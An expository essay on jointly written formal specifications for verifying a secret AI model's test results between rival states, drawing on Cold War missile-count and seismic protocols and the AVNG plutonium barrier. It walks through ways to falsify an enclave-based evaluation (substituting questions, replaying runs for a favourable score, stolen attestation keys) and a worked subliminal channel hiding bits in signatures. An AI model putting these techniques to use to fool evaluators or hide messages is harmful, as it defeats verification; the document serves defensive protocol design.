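# Jointly Written and Jointly Checked Formal Specifications Between Rival States

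## What a formal specification is and what rival states would have to agree on

A formal specification describes a system in a mathematical language, exactly enough for a computer program to analyze. Cryptographers write them for protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages that let parties who distrust each other or the network between them agree on a key, prove who they are or compute something together. Two rival governments might want one for a test of an AI model. Suppose State M has built the model and keeps secret its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. State T has written test questions and keeps those secret too. Both want to know how the model does on the questions, but neither will show the other its secret. They plan to run the test inside a protected area of a processor, and each wants to be sure that the other can neither falsify the result nor learn anything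 beyond it.

M needs secrecy because anyone who copies the weights has the model. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons why T needs it too. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who has seen the questions can train the model to pass them. An agreement could well call for such tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must measure how far a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction before they deploy it on a large scale.

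Friendly parties have already run tests like this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic, which used an old public model and a public set of biology questions in place of secret ones. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran a proprietary Google model against unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing cost. M and T would also have to negotiate agreements and review code, but without the goodwill these parties had.

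### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a new key each time it starts. If the chip works as its maker intends, M will see only scrambled data, even if M owns the building and the machine.

An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which code is running in the enclave. Trask and colleagues explain how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check the chip's signatures. As software loads, the chip computes and signs a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. T compares this fingerprint with that of the code both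 states approved, and releases its questions only if they match.

T has to be able to rebuild the software from its source and get the same fingerprint; otherwise the fingerprint is useless to T. T also has to believe that the chip's maker guards its keys and will not collude with M. That belief is usually reasonable between two companies, but it is harder to justify between rival states, because the maker probably answers to the laws of one of them or of an ally. Harack warns that industry did not design this technology to resist a determined attack by a great power, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among its severe security problems.

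### A protocol of three messages

Suppose the enclave, E, is in M's data centre with the agreed code and M's model already loaded, and the fingerprint `h` covers both. A minimal test could then run as follows.

| Step | Message | What the receiver checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. E to T | `sign((h, pkE), skC)` | T checks the chip's signature, and that `h` is the agreed fingerprint |
| 2. T to E | `aenc((q, n), pkE)` | E checks that the message decrypts with its own private key |
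| 3. E to T | `sign((h, n, r), skC)` | T checks the signature and `h`, and that `n` is the number it sent |

`skC` is the chip's private signing key, and `pkE` is a public key that E made when it started. Anyone can encrypt to `pkE` (`aenc`), but only E can decrypt. The questions are `q`, the result is `r`, and `n` is a random number that T picks for this one test. Anyone can read the signed messages, and M will insist on this so that it can see that message 3 contains a score and none of M's weights. Signing the result together with a fingerprint follows *Attestable Audits* (2025), in which the enclave issues an attestation that ties the hashes of the model and test to one result.

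The table, including its right-hand column, is the protocol model, the part of a specification that states who sends which message, when, and what each party checks. Engineers often sketch protocols as arrows labelled with messages, which leaves out the checks in the right-hand column. In *ProVerif 2.05*, the manual for a program that analyses protocols, Blanchet, Smyth and colleagues (2023) criticise arrow notation for this omission. Two teams that agree on the arrows can still build different systems, for example if only one of the systems checks `n`.

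The next part is the threat model, which lists the attacker's powers, including the keys, machines or parties that the attacker already controls. When T's questions need protecting, the attacker is M, which runs everything outside the enclave, carries every message, and can start any number of other enclaves running any code. M does not have `skC`. When M's weights need protecting, the attacker is T. Each state would therefore sign a text that treats it as the attacker in half of the analysis.

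The last part is the property list, which contains the statements that must hold in every run. One is a secrecy property, which requires that the attacker never obtains the questions, whatever it does.

`not attacker(q)`

Another is a correspondence property. Blanchet (2008), in *Automatic Verification of Correspondences for Security Protocols*, defines a correspondence as a claim that if one event has happened, certain others happened before it. For T the useful claim is that if T accepts a result, the agreed code produced it, and produced it from T's questions:

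`event(accepts(q, r)) ==> event(ran(h, q, r))`

The events are markers in the protocol model, here at the point where T accepts and the point where E finishes computing. They send nothing and do not help the attacker. M would add a secrecy property for its weights.

The three-message protocol keeps `q` secret but fails the correspondence property. M holds back message 3 and reads `n` from it. M then starts a second enclave with the same code and model, so the fingerprint matches, and sends it `n` with some questions about gardening. The second enclave returns a properly signed message with the same `h` and `n` and a reassuring score. M passes this message on, every check in the right-hand column succeeds, and T records the score for the gardening questions as the result of its weapons test.

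One repair is to replace `n` in message 3 with `hash(n)`. T can still recognise its own number by computing the hash itself, but M cannot recover `n` from the hash and so cannot attach `n` to other questions. The handshake in the manual by Blanchet and colleagues has a similar flaw. A server signs a session key without naming the intended client, so a dishonest client can carry the signed key into someone else's session. Adding the intended client's identity to the signed message stops the attack.

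### The symbolic model and the protocol verifier

The gardening attack is short enough to find by hand, but in a protocol with a dozen messages, people miss such attacks for years. Ordinary testing does not help much because, as Blanchet observes, these errors appear only when someone malicious takes part. People therefore use protocol verifiers, programs that search for a proof of each property or for an attack on it. ProVerif and Tamarin are two of the best known.

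Both can work in the symbolic model, a protocol model in which cryptography counts as perfect and the attacker controls the network. Messages are expressions, much as in school algebra, and rules fix what anyone can do with them. For public-key encryption the rule is

`adec(aenc(m, pk(k)), k) = m`

which means that whoever holds the private key `k` can recover `m` from the encrypted message. No other rule recovers it. The attacker may read, alter, delete and inject messages and apply any listed operation to whatever it has collected. It cannot guess a key or exploit a weakness in a real cipher. A proof in the symbolic model is therefore compatible with a bad choice of cipher, and the states would have to settle that choice separately.

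The simple form of secrecy above also means only that the attacker cannot obtain the whole of `q`. It does not prevent M from inferring something about the questions from the score. A stricter property used in verification, strong secrecy, partly addresses this by requiring that the attacker cannot even tell that the secret has changed. A useful test will fail this requirement by design, since different questions should give different scores.

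The verifier has to consider any number of simultaneous runs (the gardening attack needs two enclaves). Blanchet notes that the problem is undecidable when the number of runs has no bound, which means no program can answer correctly for every protocol and always finish. In practice, a state that submits a specification will see one of three outcomes.

- **A proof.** No attack exists within the protocol model and the threat model.
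- **An attack.** The verifier prints the steps, and engineers on either side can follow them without trusting the program that found them.
- **No answer.** ProVerif reports that it cannot prove the property and has found no real attack either. Tamarin, according to the manual of the Tamarin Prover, may simply not terminate, and a user must then guide the proof by hand.

ProVerif fails to verify some correct protocols because, to handle unlimited runs, it does not track how many times each action has occurred. It can therefore flag a possible attack that would need a one-time step to happen twice. Whatever it does prove holds in the model. The method that Blanchet described in 2008 had trouble with protocols that keep a value secret and later reveal it. A clause under which T publishes its questions a year after the test would have that form. The drafters could rewrite the model until the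 proof succeeds, but they would then have to agree that the rewritten model still describes the same protocol.

Proofs of this general kind exist for enclaves. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) used Tamarin on the attestation protocol of a cloud system and proved secrecy, and also that attested results correspond to correct execution on validated inputs. That is close to what M and T need. But the model treats how the attestation report is made and checked as a black box, so the proof could miss faults in those steps. Attestation standards can be flawed. Helmholtz's *Tamarin Prover*, an entry in a research-software directory, records a 2025 analysis that found attacks on SPDM, a standard for hardware attestation.

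### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers the properties on the list and no others. Take the repaired protocol, and let M feed message 2 to the same enclave ten times. If the model's answers vary from run to run, M collects ten scores and forwards the one it likes best. The questions stay secret, and the agreed code did compute that score from them, so both properties hold and M has cheated anyway. What the list lacked was a one-to-one correspondence, under which each run of the test requires its own earlier submission by T:

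`inj-event(ran(h, q, r)) ==> inj-event(sends(q))`

Professionals make omissions like this too. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two designs that build attestation into TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Both designs send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. Their goals covered the evidence, its freshness and its link to a key, but no longer included authenticating the server, so an attacker could divert the connection to a different server. With the same omission, T could end up connected to a genuine enclave that runs the right code but is in a building no inspector has visited.

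The proof also applies to a model of the program, while the enclave runs the program itself. Trask and colleagues admit that in the Google test, the engineers could not rebuild the AI model's software entirely from open components, so some of the code escaped inspection, and the evaluating institute accepted this. Outsiders also could not independently reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. A rival would be foolish to accept such gaps, though partners can.

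Everything above depends on the threat model's assumption that the hardware keeps `skC` out of M's reach. If M obtains that key, it can sign a false attestation containing its own public key, T will encrypt the questions to M, and both properties will fail. A verifier will find this attack immediately, but only if the threat model allows for it, so the people who write the threat model decide whether the check covers it.

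### Three questions for the precedents

Two kinds of experience are relevant to M and T. Rival states have written technical documents together, mostly without machine-checked proofs. Separate teams, mostly not rivals, have checked a single formal specification. Three questions help to judge how useful a case of either kind is to M and T.

The states would have to agree on who writes the text and who settles disputes over it. Several changes could stop the gardening attack (T could sign its questions, for instance), and somebody has to choose among them. Somebody also has to decide whether the chip's maker counts as honest, and the two states have opposite interests in that decision if the maker is based in one of them.

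Each side needs a way to check the text without trusting the other. T will not take M's word that a verifier on M's computer printed "true", so T must be able to confirm the proof with tools it chooses, and to confirm that the machine in front of it matches the text.

The states would have to agree on the specification's legal standing, which determines how flaws can be corrected. Replacing `n` with `hash(n)` changes one term in one message. If the protocol is in the body of a treaty, even that change may need the consent of two legislatures, and the flaw remains while they deliberate. If the protocol is in a technical annex with its own rule for changes, a commission of the parties might correct it in weeks, though a state would want to know how much else the commission could change.

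## Authenticating missile counts and seismic data in the Cold War

Gustavus Simmons was a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the 1970s and 1980s he worked on protocols for use between the United States and the Soviet Union, on the assumption that either side would cheat if it could. One was for counting missiles and another was for sending seismic data. The missile protocol had a flaw, and M and T could easily build the same kind of flaw into their own.

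### Counting missiles without locating them

In 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, as Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels*. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the number of missiles as 100. Giant trucks would move the missiles around at random, and an observer could not tell whether a given truck was carrying one. A Soviet first strike would then have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of destroying the 100 missiles.

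The Soviets would still want to count the missiles. ScienceBlogs, summarising an earlier version of Simmons's history, describes a sealed unit in each silo, with sensors to detect a missile and a Soviet-made cryptographic module. For each count, the Soviets would send the Americans a new set of numbers to enter into the units. Each unit would output "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum, and the Americans would pass both on to Moscow. Only the Americans would know which unit's serial number belonged to which silo, so Moscow could check that at most 100 of the 1,000 results were "missile" without learning where the missiles were. The new numbers presumably stopped the Americans from reusing an old result, as `n` was meant to do in the three-message protocol.

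The Soviets had to be sure that the Americans could not change "missile" to "no missile", so the Americans had to be unable to produce a valid checksum themselves. The Americans had to be sure that each answer carried only one bit of information, since anything extra might identify the silo. They wanted to understand every part of a message before letting it leave. These demands conflict. If the Americans could predict every bit of a valid message, they could forge one, but if they could not, they had to trust that the unpredictable bits were harmless.

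*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the proposed solution, called message authentication without secrecy. Suppose the message is 48 bits long. The unit adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits as one block with a secret key `e`. Anyone who holds a different key, `d`, can decrypt the block but cannot make a new one. Only 2^48 of the 2^64 possible blocks decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a forger who guesses a block without `e` has a chance of success of 1 in 65,536 (2^16). The Soviets accept a block if the zeros are there. The Americans, as hosts, also hold `d`, so before forwarding a block they can decrypt it and check that it contains only the agreed message and the zeros.

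### The subliminal channel

Simmons saw that the hosts can check what a block decrypts to, but not which of several equivalent blocks the unit could have sent. A dishonest builder can exploit this.

1. The builder secretly gives the unit two encryption keys, `e1` and `e2`, and tells the hosts that there is only one. The cipher is such that a block made with either key decrypts under `d` to the same message.
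2. The unit encrypts its answer with `e1` to send a hidden 0, or with `e2` to send a hidden 1.
3. The hosts decrypt the block with `d`, find the agreed message and the zeros, and let it through.
4. The receiver also decrypts it with `d`. It then encrypts the message again with both secret keys and sees which result matches the block it received. That gives it the hidden bit.

The hosts' check worked, and the message contained nothing extra. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because it operates in full view of the hosts, yet detecting it can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

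In this form the channel has a price. Each message now has two acceptable blocks, so a forger who guesses is twice as likely to hit one, and 16 bits of authentication become 15. To hide `l` bits, the builder needs 2^`l` acceptable blocks for each message. If the message has `m` bits and the authentication `r`, the forger's chance becomes

`2^(m+l) / 2^(m+r) = 2^-(r-l)`

so `r - l` bits of authentication are left.

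Ten bits are enough to single out one silo, because 2^10 is 1,024. If a unit knows which silo it is in, it can hide that number in its answer, and Moscow will learn the missile's location as well as its presence. With 16 bits of authentication, hiding ten leaves six, so a forged answer would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting through. That would be a poor choice for a government worried about false counts, but one that wants a list of targets might accept it. It could also add more authentication bits at the start, or spread the ten hidden bits over ten counts if it could tell which answers came from the same unit. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, likewise points out that a sensor hiding only a few bits at a time could eventually reveal its location.

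### Hidden messages in ordinary signatures

Simmons later showed that some digital signature schemes can carry hidden messages without any loss of authentication. In one, designed by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, a signed message is about three times as long as the message itself. One third is the message, one third provides the authentication, and the last third is taken up by a random number, but a hidden message can use that space.

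A toy version with small numbers makes this concrete. Everyone knows the prime 23 and the base 5. The signer has a secret key `u = 6` and publishes the remainder of 5^6 after division by 23, which is 8. To sign the message 9, the signer picks a number `t`, which is supposed to be random, and computes two values:

`x = 5^t (mod 23)`

`y`, chosen so that `9 = 6x + ty (mod 22)`

The signature is the pair `(x, y)`. Anyone can check it by confirming that `8^x · x^y` and `5^9` leave the same remainder after division by 23. If the signer picks `t = 3`, the signature is (10, 5). If the signer picks `t = 7`, it is (17, 15). Both are valid signatures on the same message.

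No outsider can tell whether `t` was random. A unit that wants to send the number 7 secretly uses `t = 7`. A receiver who knows `u` puts the signature into the second equation, `9 = 6·17 + 15t (mod 22)`, and solves for `t`. In real use the numbers run to hundreds of digits, so one signature can hide far more than the location of a silo. In 1998, Simmons wrote that signatures in the most popular schemes could potentially conceal a couple of hundred bits.

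A receiver who knows `u` can also forge the signer's signatures, so the signer has to trust the receiver completely. In *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)*, Simmons calls this a protocol weakness. It would hardly have mattered in the silos, because the signing module and the receiver would both have been Soviet.

A unit can also hide bits without sharing its key. It tries different values of `t` until an agreed part of `x` matches the hidden message. Anderson and colleagues estimate that hiding ten bits takes about a thousand tries, which is easy for a computer. Each further bit doubles the number of tries, so this method is much slower than sharing the key.

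As a remedy, *Nuclear Command and Control* proposes a signature scheme that uses no random number, such as RSA, a widely used public-key system. With a properly made RSA key, each message has exactly one valid signature, so the unit cannot choose between signatures. The hosts must still check how the key was made, because a badly chosen RSA key can allow several valid signatures on one message. They must also watch for signals outside the signature, such as a slightly late answer that stands for a 1.

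A signature scheme that a treaty relies on can also fail quickly. Besides ElGamal's scheme, Simmons used one by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, which he considered the most attractive and practical for a subliminal channel. The mathematician J. M. Pollard broke the scheme within a week of Simmons's talk.

### What became of the silo scheme

According to ScienceBlogs, the company TRW designed the silo scheme with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking agency. Experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was supposed to work only on the hardware. The NSA told Simmons that his method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme. ScienceBlogs reports that Simmons attributed this to its high cost, not to the flaw he had found.

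It is less clear whether the Soviets ever saw the protocol. *Nuclear Command and Control* states that the Carter administration "proposed a deal" to them. Anderson and colleagues go further, writing that the two countries "had decided" to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. Simmons, who was there, writes only that the United States "was considering" the protocol, and describes what the signatures would have had to do for the Soviet Union to accept it. His account suggests that the United States had not yet presented the plan to the Soviets, although it does not rule out an informal approach.

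The history of the MX, a newer American missile, somewhat supports that reading. Its planners also considered hiding missiles among many shelters. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, from the American defence information centre DSIAC, describes viewing ports in the shelter roofs that would let Soviet satellites see that a shelter was empty. The planners chose viewing ports because they assumed that Moscow would never agree to on-site inspections. Officials who believed that had little reason to offer Moscow a sensor in every silo.

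Even the type of missile is in some doubt. The ScienceBlogs account ties the scheme to a limit on Minuteman missiles in SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty. A reader objected that SALT II contained no such reduction, and the site suggests that Simmons may have been thinking of the MX. The Congressional Research Service (1981) listed a shell game for the MX among nine proposals then before Congress. This uncertainty doesn't affect the mathematics, but it limits the case's value as a precedent. An American company and agency designed the protocol, and no public evidence shows that a Soviet engineer ever commented on it.

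### Seismic data that both sides can trust

Under a nuclear test ban, the inspector wants seismometers on the host's territory to detect underground explosions. The inspector fears that the host will alter the data. The host fears that the equipment will transmit something other than seismic data, or that the inspector will invent a record of an explosion and publish it.

Protecting the instruments was fairly simple. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes seismometers in a steel tube, lowered into a drill hole that is then filled with concrete. The seismometers would detect any attempt to dig them out. But the data had to cross the host's territory to reach the inspector, and protecting it in transit took several attempts.

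One approach gives the station and the inspector a shared secret key. The host needs the key to read the data, but having it in advance would also let the host forge them. The compromise was to use a new key for every message and give the host the old one as soon as the message had been sent. Simmons points out that the host must then trust the other side until the key arrives, which may be an unacceptable risk with a long message. By the time the host finds something improper in the data, the inspector already has it. The shared key also leaves disputes unsettled, because the inspector can use it to forge records that a third government cannot tell from the station's.

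Public-key cryptography removes the need for that temporary trust. The station signs the data with a secret key, and the host holds the matching public key from the start. The host can read and check everything before forwarding it, but cannot forge anything. The designers also had a practical reason to choose RSA over one-time authentication codes, which use up a fresh secret key for every message. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a station would send about 100 million bits a day, or some 12 megabytes.

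Someone might still know the signing key. If the inspector installed it, the host could dismiss any incriminating record as a forgery. Either government could also disown a signed message by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected. The answer was to have the station generate its own key after both sides had sealed the station, so no official ever held the key.

Whichever side builds the station, the other will suspect hidden functions. Several proposals used a method called cut and choose, in which one side builds a batch of identical devices and the other picks some to take apart. The protection is only statistical. If the builder rigs one of ten devices, the other side has a 50% chance of finding it by opening five.

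Simmons's design in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) makes this suspicion less important by chaining together two or more private authentication channels, one from each party. The host might supply one signing device and the inspector another, and a record would count only if it carried both signatures. The inspector could not invent an explosion, nor could the host remove one, without the other's signature. If the host published its own key to cast doubt on an awkward record, the inspector's signature would still authenticate it. A third government that wanted the same assurance could add its own device. Each party has to trust only the part it supplied, and an undetectable forgery would require all of them to collude.

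After nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons called this a complete technical solution. It is complete under his assumptions that the data acquisition system exists and that cheating happens only through manipulation of the data. A seismometer in the wrong place would pass every check. The chain also does not by itself stop the inspector's device from hiding messages in its signatures, so the host would need a separate safeguard, such as a signature scheme without random numbers.

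Sandia recommended public-key authentication again in 1996, when states were preparing a worldwide network of monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* compared the effects of authenticating data at various points in the network, or not at all, and favoured authenticating it at all critical stations. The case for public keys is stronger with many parties than with two, because if every member state needed a shared secret key to check the data, any of them could also forge it.

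### Writing the missing property down

The experts who approved the silo protocol could have checked that the Americans were unable to forge an answer and that a decrypted answer contained only "missile" or "no missile", and both properties would have held. To find the subliminal channel, they also had to ask whether a unit working on the Soviets' behalf could send the same permitted answer in more than one valid form. That question concerns the threat model as well as the list of properties to check, because an honest unit would never use the choice of form to send extra information.

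The same gap exists in M and T's protocol. M reads message 3 and sees a score, a fingerprint and a signature. If the chip's maker secretly works for T and the signature scheme uses a random number, the chip can hide part of a secret in that number. The model's weights are far too large to leak this way, but an encryption key is small enough. At ten bits per signature, 26 signatures would carry a 256-bit key, which T could use if it had stolen an encrypted copy of the weights. Limiting the length of the score would not help, because the signature is the same length whatever it hides.

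A protocol verifier would miss this attack if the engineers wrote the signature as `sign(message, key)`, as they did in the three-message protocol. In the symbolic model, that expression has only one value for a given message and key, so the chip cannot choose between signatures. The verifier could then report that the weights stay secret even though the real system could leak them.

To test for the leak, the engineers would have to include the random number in the formal model, as `sign(message, key, t)`, and let a dishonest chip choose `t` after looking at the weights. They would also need to add the property that if two models get the same score on the same questions, T cannot tell from message 3 which of them took the test. A signature scheme that lets the chip choose `t` freely fails this test, while a scheme with exactly one valid signature per message can pass. M would insist on the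 property, but T might object to a threat model that treats the chip's maker as T's accomplice.

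## Joint specifications for measuring secret plutonium

Simmons's protocols came from one side only. Between 1996 and 2002, American and Russian engineers worked on verification equipment with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from a research centre in Vienna, the two countries wanted to be able to place plutonium from weapons under IAEA inspection while keeping its properties secret.

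An IAEA inspector normally reads detailed radiation data off the instrument, but data from weapon plutonium would reveal secrets. The three parties therefore needed an information barrier, which is equipment and procedures that turn a secret measurement into an agreed yes-or-no answer.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), a paper with authors from all three parties, reports that a joint team of experts had been at work since December 1997. By 2001 the team had provisionally agreed on "general technical requirements" and "functional specifications" for the AVNG, a measuring system that would use neutrons and gamma rays. These were engineering documents, not formal specifications. But like M and T, the experts had to agree in writing on what a machine must do when one side has secrets and the other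 doubts the answers.

### Three attributes and a missing number

The experts agreed that the machine would test three attributes of whatever was in a sealed container:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.
- The mass of the plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 distinguishes weapon-grade plutonium from other kinds. VCDNP defines weapon-grade plutonium as at least 93% plutonium-239. If all the rest is plutonium-240, the ratio is at most 7/93, or about 0.075, so weapon-grade material passes.

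Langner and colleagues write that the parties had yet to define the mass threshold for the third attribute, and that it would most likely depend on the inventory. It was harder to agree on than 0.1, which describes weapon plutonium in general and reveals little about any particular bomb. Setting the threshold just below a component's true mass would reveal that mass, but setting it far below would let the host remove most of the plutonium and still pass.

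The engineers could continue their work without the number. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, records that an American machine shown to a Russian delegation in August 2000 set the number at 500 grams. A later paper on the AVNG gives 2 kilograms as an example. Leaving the number blank suggests that technical experts can agree on the form of a test before anyone decides how strict it should be, and that the strictness depends on what the host is willing to declare.

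A formal specification could contain a similar blank. M and T might write the threshold for passing their test as a variable `m` and prove their properties for every value of `m`, so they would not have to redo the proofs when their governments chose the threshold. But the proofs would also hold for a useless threshold, such as one gram of plutonium.

The parties would also have to limit how often anyone could change the threshold, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a mass that a single answer would not. Suppose a component weighs between 0 and 8 kilograms, and the inspector may choose a new threshold for each measurement. The inspector starts at 4 kilograms, moves to 2 or 6 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. If the machine measures accurately, ten answers will locate the mass to within 8 grams, because 8,000 divided by 2^10 is about 7.8.

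People can misstate a threshold in ordinary prose even after everyone has agreed on it. *Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005), a paper by Russian and American engineers, lists the second attribute as a plutonium-240/239 ratio that "exceeds" the threshold, which is the reverse of the 2001 agreement. It was probably a slip, since the inverse ratio, 239 to 240, does have to exceed a threshold (of 10). A machine built to that description would reject weapon plutonium and accept the plutonium that the test was meant to exclude. Someone could make the same mistake in a formula by writing `>` for `<`, but a program could catch it by checking the formula against a few known samples.

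### Inside the AVNG

The AVNG combines two standard instruments. A gamma-ray detector identifies plutonium and measures the ratio of its isotopes, and a neutron counter supplies the other data needed to calculate the plutonium's mass. Langner and colleagues describe the rules that the draft specification set for everything around the instruments.

The machine has an open mode and a secure mode. In open mode, with a harmless sample inside, inspectors can see all the raw data. In secure mode, they see only a yes or no. The machine is in secure mode by default, and the operator does not control the switches that select the mode. In the Russian-built version, the container selects the mode. Budnikov and colleagues explain that the test containers have two circular grooves, which light sensors detect to switch the machine to open mode.

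The software is stored in read-only memory and contains only the functions the measurement needs. The machine has no hard drives, and secret data go only into volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power stops. If someone opens a door during a secure measurement, a separate device called the security watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data. The watchdog does not restore the power until the machine is back in open mode. Signals that cross the barrier, such as the result sent to the display, pass through devices that let data travel in only one direction.

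All this protects the host, but the inspector worries that the machine may measure correctly in open mode and be rigged to give false results in secure mode. The specification therefore separates the security functions from the measuring functions. Apart from the power supply, nothing connects the watchdog and the security switches directly to the measuring equipment, so that equipment receives no signal showing whether the sample is secret. It should therefore behave the same way in both modes, and inspectors can treat what they see in open mode as evidence of how it behaves in secure mode.

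*AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains how the finished machine applies this idea using a measurement computer and a control computer. The control computer receives the signal from the container sensors but cannot send information to the measurement computer. According to Budnikov and colleagues, the machine physically disconnects the lines between the two during a measurement. The measurement computer then deletes the data, closes a relay and sends its result.

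However, Budnikov and colleagues also write that the control computer displays the results. This computer therefore knows which containers have grooves, and it also turns on the green light. If the host had tampered with it, it could show green for every container without grooves, whatever the measurement computer reported. The inspector needs a property like this one:

`event(green(c)) ==> event(passed(c))`

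The property is that the light turns green for container `c` only if the measurement computer passed `c`. It holds if the control computer has not been tampered with, but fails if the threat model lets the host reprogram that computer. Inspectors could catch crude reprogramming by having an empty container without grooves measured in secure mode. Subtler reprogramming might produce a false green light only when an operator pressed two buttons at once, and inspectors would have to examine the control computer itself to rule that out.

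The secrecy rules also made faults hard to diagnose. American engineers built two prototypes before the AVNG, in 1999 and 2000, and both had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. The machines gave no diagnostic information in secure mode, so the engineers spent a great deal of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggest changing the specification to give the host a private display of error codes, behind a one-way device so that the host could not use it to tamper with the machine. The inspector would have to accept a display that only the host can read. The engineers discovered the need for this display only by building and running the machines. A proof that the barrier leaked nothing would not have revealed it, because the proof would still hold for a machine that broke down without reporting the fault.

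### Construction and demonstration in Russia

VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed town of Sarov, built the AVNG from Russian and American parts under a contract with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Budnikov and colleagues report that VNIIEF built the neutron counter, with 164 helium tubes, and a shielded room for the whole system. Los Alamos was to export the measuring equipment, and the Russians adapted analysis programs from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, note that the Russian design relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems had, and that it used a shielded room where American designs had used shielded boxes.

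Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, gives an American participant's view of the work. In the early years the experts met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and exchanged messages freely. The narrowness of the task helped. The parties had fixed the three attributes and assumed that all three needed protection, so Russia did not have to analyse how each might leak. Luke doubts that the Americans could have taken part in such an analysis. The project still took much too long, partly because of budgets and policymakers, and staff turnover caused further delays. Luke concludes that adversaries can design a measuring system together, but it takes a great deal of work.

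VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG in June 2009, more than eleven years after the experts began. Thron and colleagues describe three days of tests. The machine was in a secure area, and the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere with a telephone. Each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's work, so they needed some assurance that it was genuine. They asked the operators by telephone to "smile and wave at the camera", and later saw them do it. Each day they also handed over an object the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. They chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next, and once had them run a calibration with an empty container instead of the one holding the radioactive sources. The results matched what each choice should have produced.

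The baggage tag did the same job as `n`, the random number in the three-message protocol, by showing that the video was new. It did not show that the machine in the video ran the agreed software, just as `n` did not show which questions the enclave had answered. The samples were better protected. One Russian institute made them, another measured and sealed them, American experts checked the data, and the participants checked the seal again at Sarov. Thron and colleagues describe all this as many layers of measures that each add some confidence, and do not claim that it amounts to proof.

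### Certification and authentication

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) distinguishes two checks that such a machine must pass. In host certification, the host checks that the machine will not leak the host's secrets. In equipment authentication, the inspector checks that it measures and reports accurately. White records that the AVNG was certified for use at the Russian facility, so it passed the first check. According to VCDNP, the Trilateral Initiative left authentication unresolved.

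MacArthur and colleagues list design principles for each of the two checks, and most appear on both lists, including simplicity, few functions, complete documentation and parts that people can inspect. Neither side wants the other to install a "black box", a component that only its supplier understands.

The host and the inspector conflict over access because each wants to be the last to have the machine to itself. In the slides for their talk, MacArthur and colleagues reduce the problem to the question "Who gets it last?" Suppose the host takes the machine apart, finds no hidden transmitter and certifies it. If the inspector then takes it apart in private, the inspector could install a transmitter, so the host can no longer rely on its certification. If the host gets the machine back for another look, the host could install a switch that turns on the green light.

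The inspector cannot wait until after the measurement to examine the machine used, even though it is the only one the inspector really wants to examine. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues assume in *Defining the Questions* that equipment that has recorded secret data will never leave the host country, and that the inspecting side will never be allowed to analyse it.

MacArthur and colleagues write that the host requires total confidence, while the inspector requires only "appropriate" confidence. They argue that this is less unfair than it sounds because either side can veto the design, and because in most agreements the host of one inspection is the inspector in the next, which discourages abuse. The second reason would not help T much if only M had a model worth inspecting.

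M and T would have one advantage over the plutonium experts, because both can compute the fingerprint of the software that is about to run, even if the other side had it last. The attestation does not cover the processor, though, so they would still argue over who gets the processor last.

### Who builds the machine

The host can build the machine and let the inspector examine it, as the Americans did with the one they showed the Russians in 2000. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton researcher who works on disarmament verification, warns in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that if you own the weapon, build the machine and control the surroundings, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

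The inspector can build the measuring equipment instead, and MacArthur and colleagues say most IAEA inspections work this way. The host then has to worry about hidden transmitters and subliminal channels. Luke argues that when the items are secret, the host will end up supplying the equipment anyway, because its safety and security rules apply to anything that enters its nuclear facilities.

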